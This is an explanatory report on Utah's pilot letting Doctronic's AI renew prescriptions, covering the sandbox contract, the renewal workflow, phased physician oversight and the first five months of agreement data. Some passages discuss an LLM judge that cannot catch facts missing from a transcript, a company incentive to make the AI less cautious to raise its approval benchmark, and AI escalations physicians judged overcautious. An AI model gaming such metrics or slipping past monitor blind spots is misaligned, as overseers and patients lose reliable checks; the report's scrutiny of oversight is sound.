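# Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot and its first five months of results

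## What is the Utah pilot and how did it come about?

Since the winter of 2025–26, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew some of their prescriptions. The company Doctronic built the system and runs it under a temporary contract with the state. In May 2026 Utah's Department of Commerce published results from the first five months. The physicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations to renew agreed with most of them, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

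A licensed physician had to approve each of those recommendations before the renewal reached a pharmacy, because the pilot was still in the first of three planned phases. In the second phase, physicians would review decisions afterwards, and in the third they would review only a sample. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So the published figures describe an AI that advised physicians, although the state set up the pilot to evaluate autonomous renewal, in which the AI sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without a physician's approval. The trial is also small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a total of 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, based on Doctronic's own reports to the state.

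### Renewals and refills

The AI renews prescriptions, although most of the press coverage and much of the paperwork call this a refill. Strictly, a refill is the dispensing of a further quantity that a prescriber has already authorized. A doctor might prescribe 90 blood-pressure tablets with three refills, and for about a year the patient can collect each new bottle without anyone making a new medical decision. A renewal is the new authorization that someone with the authority to prescribe must issue before the pharmacist can dispense more, once the last refill is gone or the prescription has expired.

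Doctronic told the state in its proposal that people ask for a refill without realizing that the prescription has run out, and the pharmacist then has to chase the prescriber's office for a new one. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic used "refill" and "renewal" interchangeably there, but the permission it received covers renewals. Its AI may authorize another 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a new medicine or change the existing treatment.

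The distinction matters because a renewal is an act of prescribing, which state and federal laws limit to licensed medical professionals, as Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026) explained in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* In recent years, Utah's legislature has extended some prescribing authority beyond physicians to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists.

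Utah makes an exception for emergencies, when a pharmacist may supply a medicine without the prescriber's authorization if the patient is currently taking it, the pharmacy has it on file and it is not a controlled substance (a drug under special legal restrictions, usually because of the risk of abuse). The patient gets 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Most states have some version of this rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The rule is mainly for patients whose prescriber cannot be reached, and a licensed person still makes the decision.

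Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, wrote in April 2026 that a renewal calls for reassessment. The clinician should check whether the dose is still right and the medicine still works, and look for side effects, new drug interactions and any new reason not to take it. For example, the kidneys clear metformin, a common diabetes drug, so a dose that suited a patient two years ago may be wrong if her kidney function has since fallen, which a clinician would detect with a blood test. A blood-pressure medicine can begin to push the pressure too low. A patient may have become pregnant, or a hospital may have stopped the drug at discharge while pharmacy data still list it as active. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has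 changed.

Many renewals get less attention than this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its memorandum that in some primary care practices, requests go into a queue and a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent laboratory results. Doctronic made a similar observation in its proposal. Both had a reason to stress the point, since it lowers the standard an AI would have to match. The state office also conceded that precise national data on the depth of review are limited.

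### The Office of AI Policy and its agreements

Utah's Office of AI Policy, part of the Department of Commerce, approved the pilot. The legislature created the Office in 2024, Deseret News reported. Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored the legislation that allowed the state to make regulatory mitigation agreements. Under the resulting statute, chapter 72 of title 13 of the Utah Code, the Office runs an "artificial intelligence Learning Laboratory" and may negotiate these agreements to further its work. The arrangement is meant to let officials learn how to regulate AI products by watching a few in use, while companies try things that existing rules would obstruct.

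A regulatory mitigation agreement is a temporary contract among a company, the Office and whichever agency normally regulates the activity. The agency agrees to enforce certain named rules less strictly against the company. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the agency may allow time to fix a violation before a penalty or reduce the fine, and the company accepts regular audits in return. State officials often call the arrangement a regulatory sandbox. In Doctronic's case, the agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's health professionals. It went further and promised to take no enforcement action over specified rules, including those on unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The parties also specified in the contract that it is not a state endorsement of the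 product.

A company in any sector may apply. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the program is for AI products without a "good regulatory pathway" under current Utah law, either because the law is ambiguous or because it forbids them. A company whose product is forbidden argues that legislators would probably not have meant to block this kind of technology. The Office then has the difficult job of judging what an earlier legislature would have wanted had it foreseen the product.

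The applicant submits a proposal with a safety plan, which the state says it vets thoroughly, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may suggest their own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the regulating agency must approve them before anyone signs an agreement. By statute, the agreement must set limits on scope and specify the safeguards, the disclosures to consumers and the reporting that the state will audit. The Office adds that from now on outside evaluators will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, which suggests that Doctronic's application did not have to pass that step. Several Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists did review the formulary, the list of roughly 190 medicines that the system may renew, and the company dropped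 several drugs on their advice before the launch.

Boyd says these arrangements last one to three years. Doctronic's contract runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the company or the Office may end it at any time for any reason.

The Office had made agreements with two companies before Doctronic: ElizaChat, which offers AI mental health support, and Dentacor, a mobile dental service. Others have followed. By October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) had reported on pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. In *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the Office asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

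### Doctronic

Matt Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, founded Doctronic and run it as co-chief executives. Its main product is a free chatbot, anonymous by default, that explains what might be behind a health problem the user describes. The user can then pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician. The service opened to the public in September 2023, and the company counted more than 14 million chats by the time of its Utah proposal. Doctronic had physicians in all 50 states when it applied, more than 100 of them in Utah.

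When the AI refers a request to a human, it goes to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service. Doctronic physicians also did the reviews on which the May results are based.

The evidence that Doctronic brought to Utah was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its own researchers compared the AI with the clinicians who had handled the cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2%. Those results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and also impressed the Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). But the study had little to do with renewals, because diagnosing a new patient is a different task from deciding whether someone should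 stay on a drug for another three months, and no independent reviewers had checked the paper. Data on prescription refills now have to come from the pilot itself, although Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded them before the launch.

Doctronic argued that renewals were a good place to start because they take up a great deal of clinicians' time, often follow a standard set of questions and carry less risk than other patient encounters, since the patient already knows the medicine. The state was attracted by the volume of renewals, which make up roughly 80% of all medication activity according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Officials also hoped that faster renewals would mean fewer patients going without their medicines.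 The case was stronger because nearly all of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

### From signature to first results

Doctronic approached Utah about the pilot. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox." Boyd and Pavelle signed the agreement on 23 October 2025, and the Division of Professional Licensing signed last, on 24 October.

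The copy that the state has posted is headed "Draft Agreement," and the page that introduces the formulary still contains the placeholder "Type text here." The heading was probably never corrected, since the document carries electronic signatures and the summary in Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* also puts the signing in October 2025.

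The system went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Deseret News also gives December, as does Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico report. The Department of Commerce did not announce the pilot until 6 January 2026. Its news release presented Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills," and the Becker's article opened by saying that the AI would renew prescriptions "without physician involvement." That opening was misleading about how the pilot was then operating, because doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicines, as the same article explained further down. The pilot was still in Phase 1 about three months after the launch, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web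 page on the pilot.

Smith told Perrone that members of the Medical Licensing Board learned of the program from the news in January. That may explain why the board's April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) dated the agreement to 6 January, more than ten weeks after it was signed. Several later news reports also date the launch to January.

The disagreement over dates affects what "five months" means. The count seems to begin with the December start, because five months from mid-December end in mid-May, and the results were already public when Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) appeared on 27 May. Five months from the January announcement would end on 6 June, after that article was published. However, none of these accounts gives the first and last day of the data, and the Department may have counted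 January to May as five calendar months.

The contract's original term ended in October 2026. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still operating under a regulatory mitigation agreement, so the state presumably granted the extension.

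## How does the system handle a request for renewal?

Schedule B of the agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has posted online, describes the procedure step by step. Doctronic proposed this procedure and committed to following it when it signed the agreement. The software consists of several AI programs that divide the work and run on large language models, the technology behind general-purpose chatbots.

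Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is 58, lives in rural Utah and takes 10 mg of lisinopril once a day for high blood pressure. She has used her last refill and has a week of tablets left.

### From the first screen to the pharmacy

Ruth might start by scanning Doctronic's QR code at the pharmacy counter or by going to the company's website. The software checks that she is in Utah, and she has to choose a Utah pharmacy. She also has to create an account, although Doctronic's ordinary chatbot can be used anonymously.

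Before the AI discusses a patient's prescription, Doctronic must tell her who the company is and how to reach it, that she is dealing with generative AI, exactly how it will use and share her information, and how to complain to the Office of AI Policy. She must acknowledge all this before she can continue, and she must also consent to taking part in the pilot.

Ruth then completes an identity check, typically by providing a government ID and a selfie, according to Medical Economics (2026). The contract requires an outside verification company that meets IAL2, a federal standard for verifying identity. Doctronic expected to use CLEAR or ID.me. The check is partly meant to stop people from using several accounts to collect multiple supplies of the same medicine. Patients repeat it with every request.

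Ruth then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the medicine and dose and compares the name of the patient on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or the names do not match, the process stops, and she gets an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a doctor. This could happen to a patient who had recently married and changed her name.

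Doctronic may have changed the photograph step since it wrote the proposal. The five steps in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) do not include it. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the site itself lists the patient's medicines and available refills.

Either way, Doctronic checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription than the one on Ruth's bottle. Surescripts is a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and supplies records of what pharmacies have dispensed. She has none, and the record shows 10 mg of lisinopril, as the label does.

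Now the AI interviews her. Schedule B divides the interview into eight parts:

1. **The medicine.** The AI confirms the name, dose, frequency and route. Ruth swallows one 10 mg tablet each morning.
2. **The reason for it.** She takes it for high blood pressure.
3. **Whether it works.** Ruth would have to supply readings from a cuff at home.
4. **Side effects.** Lisinopril often causes a dry cough and, rarely, a dangerous swelling of the face or throat.
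5. **Interactions.** The AI asks about her other medicines and supplements. Potassium tablets would matter, because lisinopril can already raise potassium.
6. **Changes in her health.** This covers new medical events, changes in chronic conditions and whether she has had the appropriate blood tests.
7. **Allergies.**
8. **Symptoms.** The AI looks for any that might come from the drug or the condition, such as dizziness on standing.

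Software from First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, also screens for interactions, allergies and reasons not to take the medicine.

The AI asks much the same questions a careful doctor would, but it relies on Ruth for most of the answers. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended that Doctronic invite patients, on their first or second visit, to share their existing medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, though patients could decline both.

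After the interview, the AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers Ruth to a physician. Doctronic did not name the guidelines in its proposal or give the thresholds at which a case becomes too complex, so the contract doesn't show how high a home reading would have to be for the AI to refer her.

Ruth's answers raise no concerns, and the AI recommends another 90 days. In Phase 1, a Utah-licensed physician reviews the recommendation, and then the renewal goes to Ruth's pharmacy as an ordinary electronic prescription. Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the whole process "almost always takes less than 30 minutes." On its patient page, last updated in July 2026, Doctronic wrote that a physician does not need to approve each renewal. That was not yet true, because the pilot was still in Phase 1.

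The doctor who first prescribed Ruth's lisinopril gets no alert. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients have to tell their own doctors about the renewal, although Doctronic sends it to Surescripts, where a clinic with a connected record system can find it.

### When a human takes over

Suppose instead that Ruth's doctor raised her dose to 20 mg last month, but she photographed the old bottle. Surescripts returns the newer prescription, which conflicts with the label. The AI may not change a patient's treatment, and Schedule B requires automatic referral to a Utah-licensed provider when a more recent prescription has a different dose or schedule. The provider can ask Ruth what happened and prescribe the right dose.

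The system may refer patients to a video visit. Patients whose prescription the AI finds ineligible can get a code for a free visit, according to Axios. An Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City, but the system refused and transferred the request to a video chat.

The AI must automatically escalate a case if there is a newer dose, if other information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing harm. It must also escalate if there are signs that the patient is not getting proper follow-up care, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

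Ruth can also ask for a physician at any point, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says she doesn't need to give a reason. Doctronic must present this option clearly throughout the process.

Her pharmacist has the same power. If he took Ruth's blood pressure at the counter and found it very low, he could refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the company must give him a direct way to do so. He depends on a label to know that an AI was involved. Doctronic promised in Schedule B to clearly identify every AI-generated renewal to pharmacists, but did not describe what they would see. On its page for pharmacies, Doctronic tells them to expect the renewal "just like any other prescription." The renewal lists a Doctronic physician as the prescriber, and Nau told Drug Topics that it will still do so when the AI decides independently. A pharmacist who missed the label could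 easily assume that a doctor had made the decision.

### Automated monitoring

Doctronic also uses software to monitor the AI. It logs every decision point so that reviewers can trace how the system reached a recommendation. One program looks for answers that depart from medical guidelines, and another raises an alert for possible medication errors, dangerous interactions or signs that a patient is getting worse. These alerts are supposed to bring in a physician immediately.

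A second language model also reviews the transcript of every conversation and grades the first model's work against a set of criteria, a technique engineers call "LLM as a judge." The judge could detect that the AI had skipped the question about allergies. But if it has only the transcript, it cannot detect that Ruth forgot to mention an abnormal kidney test. Doctronic did not specify in the proposal which model does the judging or how often its grades match a physician's.

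The company also wrote that it would use clinical outcomes to train the AI. This appears to conflict with Doctronic's assurance to patients that it never uses their data to train AI models, unless it trains only on combined results.

### What the AI may renew

The AI may only continue an existing treatment unchanged, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not renew controlled substances, injectables or short courses of antibiotics. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out injectables "for safety's sake," but that he hopes to add some later, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes.

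Patients can renew a medicine only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth. The contract doesn't specify the limit, and Doctronic wrote only that it would depend on the medicine and the accepted standard of care.

The formulary, Schedule C of the contract, sorts the drugs into nine classes.

| Class | Number of drugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and inflammation, including allergy and asthma | 50 | Naproxen, albuterol, prednisone |
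| Heart and blood pressure | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, metoprolol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

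Doctronic calls these maintenance medications, which is a loose description. The list includes a cough-and-cold syrup and ondansetron, a drug for nausea that people often take for only a few days. Several others, such as vitamin C and loratadine, are available without a prescription.

Schedule C of the contract lists 192 drugs. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives the total as 190 but lists 191, omitting only the lidocaine patch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in a combination pill for headaches. That leaves 190 drugs, or 189 if the patch has also been removed.

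Critics object to some of the drugs that remain, and in its May memorandum the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra questions for a few of them. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, for example, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the patient to a physician.

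### The three phases

Physician oversight decreases with each phase. Under Schedule B, Phase 1 covers the first 250 patients, and a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In Phase 3, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Phase 3 also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the system's performance. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, gave the same numbers for the first two phases in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

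For Ruth, the phase determines whether a doctor could catch a mistake in time. In Phase 1, a physician can stop a bad renewal before she gets the tablets. In Phase 2, she might already be taking them when someone reads her case. In a letter to the Medical Licensing Board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised only that this review would come "soon after" the prescription. In Phase 3, the chance that a physician would ever look at her case is at most 10%, unless someone escalates it.

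Press accounts of the phases differ from the original contract. In January 2026, Fortune and Axios reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, which is far more than 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since explained that the contract changed. Originally the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions overall, but now each "medication group" advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. The Office gives no date for the change, but reporters already had the new figure in early January, so Doctronic may have planned to work this way from the start.

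The new rule could keep physicians approving prescriptions for much longer. If the medication groups are the nine classes in the formulary, physicians would have to approve 2,250 prescriptions before all nine could leave Phase 1. Classes would also advance at different times, so Ruth's lisinopril renewal might go straight to the pharmacy while physicians still had to approve every blood thinner renewal.

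The sources also disagree about Phase 2. The contract requires physicians to review every decision in that phase, and the Utah Department of Commerce mentioned random sampling only for Phase 3, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in Phase 2. The 10% figure probably belongs to Phase 3, where it is the top of the contracted range. It is still unclear whether the Phase 2 figure of 1,000 patients is now a total or applies to each medication group.

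The Office must approve a group's move to the next phase, even after the group reaches 250 prescriptions. The contract names three measures for Phase 1: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy's system. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed.

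The contract sets no target for any of these measures. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a clinical AI tool must usually reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances, so the Office may have set a target elsewhere. The Office also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But the AI's approval rate is one of Doctronic's benchmarks, and the company could raise it by making the AI less cautious.

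### Monthly reports

Doctronic's contract requires it to report to the Office every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The company must give separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, which is useful because a wrong acceptance could harm a patient, while a wrong denial usually causes a delay. It must also include complaints, its physicians' observations and excerpts from a random sample of cases, with identifying details removed.

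Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware." If Ruth went to the hospital with kidney trouble and neither she nor her doctors told Doctronic, the reports might never include it.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and judged them in "substantial compliance" with the contract. By then the Office and Doctronic had agreed to collect the main safety data first and economic and public health outcomes later. The Office says it verifies the key figures itself, and state law requires it to audit companies while their agreements are in force. Doctronic must also give the state a final report within 30 days of the end of the pilot, covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

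## What did the first five months of results show?

Utah's Department of Commerce released the main results in a data sheet in May 2026. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed these decisions and agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and 69% of the escalations. They considered the remaining escalations overcautious.

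### Recommendations to renew

For each recommendation, a physician judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. In 9% of cases the physician wanted more information first, such as confirmatory lab results, according to TechTarget. Asking for more information is milder than refusing a renewal. For example, the AI might recommend another 90 days of Ruth's lisinopril because her home blood pressure readings were good, but the physician might want to see a recent potassium test. Her case would count as a disagreement even if the test came back normal and she got her tablets a few days later.

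A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of all recommendations, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate, Fierce Healthcare reported. The state wrote in the data sheet that the second physician disagreed with the first "in most cases." This apparently happened about two-thirds of the time, since second reviews raised the share of renewals found appropriate by 6 of a possible 9 percentage points. Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 74%.

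The 97% figure is more generous than the 91% because the second review could change the result only for recommendations that the first physician had questioned. It could therefore raise the total but never lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first one approved.

In its State of Utah slides, the Office of AI Policy later told the Medical Licensing Board that physicians agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other." The slides are undated but match the agenda in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June. They don't give the rate at which physicians agreed with each other, and it can't be calculated from the published percentages because those include second opinions only on disputed cases.

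### Escalations

The AI escalated cases for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget. So some of the disagreement over its recommendations was probably about when a patient needs new tests.

Physicians agreed with the escalations in 69% of cases, as TechTarget reported. Fierce Healthcare mistakenly wrote that 69% of physicians agreed with them. It also described the escalations as denials, but after an escalation a physician still has to decide whether the patient gets the medicine.

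Physicians called the other 31% of escalations overly cautious. Boyd, the Office's director, told Perrone in July that Doctronic often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," the Office wrote in the data sheet, adding that it was not rushing to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications.

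However, if Doctronic tuned the AI to be less cautious, the AI would probably also recommend renewal for some patients who did need a physician, because it can't identify in advance which escalations physicians would consider unnecessary.

### The results for 100 requests

The percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as numbers of requests. Out of 100 typical requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first physician would approve 91% of these, or about 65.5. The second physician would approve about 4.3 more, bringing the total to about 69.8, or 97% of the 72. The percentages for escalations apply to the other 28 requests.

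| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 65.5 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 4.3 |
| Neither physician agreed | 2.2 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician judged the escalation appropriate | 19.3 |
| Physician judged it overcautious | 8.7 |

On this count, the first physician agreed with the AI's decision in about 85 of 100 requests, which is lower than the 91% because this count includes the escalations. If the company removed every overcautious escalation and changed nothing else, the AI would recommend renewal in about 81 of 100 requests instead of 72.

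The table also roughly shows what physician approval added in Phase 1. In about 6.5 of every 100 requests, a physician held up a renewal the AI was ready to grant. If the AI had worked autonomously, all 72 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy, including the 2.2 that neither physician found appropriate on the information available. Some of those patients might have been fine, but the published figures don't include what a lab test or further conversation revealed about them.

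### Why these are not results of autonomous prescribing

Much of the coverage has obscured the fact that a physician reviewed every recommendation during the five months. TechTarget wrote that the pilot uses Doctronic's system "to autonomously renew prescriptions," although the same article explained the physician review. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) ran under a headline about an AI renewing prescriptions "without a doctor." The wording may come from the state's January announcement, in which the Utah Department of Commerce said it would evaluate "autonomous AI for prescription renewals," the pilot's eventual aim.

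State officials refused the Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend the pilot, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). They therefore can't also present the results as a record of what happens without that review, and they don't appear to have tried to in the data sheet.

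According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the Department of Commerce had said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. This is almost certainly the 99.2% from Doctronic's earlier study of urgent-care visits, not a result from the pilot. The comparable figure from the pilot is 91%.

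### Safety incidents and risk ratings

The state's statement on safety incidents is older than the data sheet. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its web page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. The office had received some customer support inquiries unrelated to safety and passed them on to the company. The statement dates from 30 April at the latest, when the law firm Hooper Lundy described it in a document.

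This is mildly reassuring. But the Office had received only two monthly reports by then, and a patient who got a 90-day renewal in February would still have been taking those tablets in April. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of kidney function, take longer to appear. Doctronic is also required to report only harm it knows about, and a physician had approved each of these renewals.

The company also rated the medical risk in cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The Office reported that these cases were rated "no risk," "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk." In its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, it described the risk levels as "generally mild." The ratings apply to the disagreements, so "minor risk" doesn't mean that a patient suffered minor harm. Hooper Lundy called them ratings of "reported incidents," which makes it sound as if patients had been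 hurt.

The ratings are hard to interpret because the Office hasn't named the method behind them. On its web page, it called the method a "previously published medical risk rating framework." In their April letter, state officials mentioned an "established academic scoring procedure," presumably the same method. Without the name, an outside physician can't look up what "minor-to-moderate" means, how many levels are above it, or whether a rating reflects the most likely outcome or the worst one.

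It is also unclear which disagreements Doctronic rated. If it included the overcautious escalations, which outnumbered questioned renewals in the May figures, the disagreements would look milder overall, because an unnecessary escalation usually causes a delay. The Office did not report how many of the questioned renewals Doctronic rated "minor-to-moderate," which would be a more useful number.

An outside team also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The team found potential vulnerabilities under "adversarial usage," when someone tries to trick the system. The Office did not describe these vulnerabilities. It concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevented unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

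### The missing number of cases

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gave the number of requests behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The state should have the number from Doctronic's monthly reports.

The pilot's phase doesn't show how many requests it has handled, either. The state now counts 250 prescriptions for each medication group, so the pilot could have handled far more than 250 requests and still be in Phase 1.

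If requests came at an even pace, Nonalgorithmic's figure of 2,317 from January through September gives a rough estimate of 1,290 in the first five months. The AI would have recommended about 930 renewals, including about 28 that neither physician found appropriate. The real numbers are probably lower, since new services tend to start slowly. If there were only 300 requests, the same percentages would give six or seven such renewals, and one or two different decisions would noticeably change the result.

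The pilot must have had fewer patients than requests. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, but he gave no figures.

The published accounts contain only overall rates, with no breakdown by medicine. An agreement rate of 91% could mean that physicians agreed about equally often on every kind of drug, or that they approved nearly all the allergy tablets and questioned a quarter of the blood thinners. The state needs the breakdown to decide which medication groups may advance.

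It is also unclear what the state counted as a case. The AI's recommendations and escalations add up to 100%, so there is no separate category for people who dropped out because the software couldn't read a label or verify their identity. The state may have excluded them or counted them as escalations. If it excluded them, the AI made a recommendation for less than 72% of the people who came for a renewal.

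### What has happened since May

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in July 2026. That month, Perrone reported that human doctors were reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals and that the company expected to start fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the partnership began, Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in its first phase. By October, Bruce was listing Doctronic among four AI pilots in Utah. None of these accounts includes a date for Phase 2, and as far as the public record shows, the state has not announced that any medication group has entered it.

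The September total helps explain the slow progress. If the AI kept recommending renewal in 72% of cases, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations by the end of that month. Spread evenly over the nine classes in the formulary, that is about 185 each, well below the threshold of 250. But patients request some classes more than others, so a common class such as heart and blood pressure drugs may have reached the threshold while smaller ones, such as eye drugs, were far below it. Officials wrote in their April letter that the system must also show "consistent safety."

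The total is also the main new figure since the data sheet. Doctronic told Perrone that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026, and the Office has started an independent evaluation of the reported data. Until one of these is published, the May percentages remain the best evidence of how often physicians agree with the AI.

The contract's first term ended in October 2026. Doctronic had to request the one extension allowed at least 30 days earlier, by about 24 September, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to decide before the term expired. Neither seems to have announced the outcome, but the Office presumably agreed, since Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still operating in December.

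If the Office granted the full 12 months, the pilot can continue until October 2027. Doctronic's final report, originally due in November 2026, would then be due about a month after the pilot ends.

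## Does agreement with physicians show that the system is safe?

Agreement with physicians is evidence in the system's favor, but agreement alone doesn't show that the AI could safely renew prescriptions without them. The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 1,827 internists in Utah, made this objection in a letter to the Medical Licensing Board on 25 June. It wanted evaluators to also check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for groups that medicine has historically underserved.

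The College represents doctors, and the AI would take over some of their work, but the College's argument holds regardless. Suppose Ruth had an abnormal kidney test last month and forgot to mention it. The AI recommends another 90 days of lisinopril, and the physician approves based on the information the AI gathered. The state would count this as agreement, even though the AI and the physician both missed the problem.

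### How much a small sample can show

The state hasn't published the number of cases, so any calculation of statistical uncertainty has to assume one. If the results cover 250 patients, the size of Phase 1 in the original contract, and each patient made one request, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals (72%) and the first physician would have approved about 164 of them.

The standard error of the 91% agreement rate is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 180), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 87% to 95%. True agreement rates in this range fit the result reasonably well.

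The real sample was probably larger. Nonalgorithmic's total for January through September implies up to about 930 recommendations in the first five months, which would narrow the interval to about 89–93%. With either sample size, a poor agreement rate is unlikely to have looked good by chance alone.

Rare harms are much harder to measure, so the lack of any reported serious incident in the first three months is weak evidence of safety. If none of n patients has an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because, at a true rate of p, the chance that all n patients avoid the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 250 patients, the limit is 1.2%, or about one patient in 83.

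| Renewals with no serious event | Highest true rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 83) |
| 930 | 0.32% (1 in 310) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

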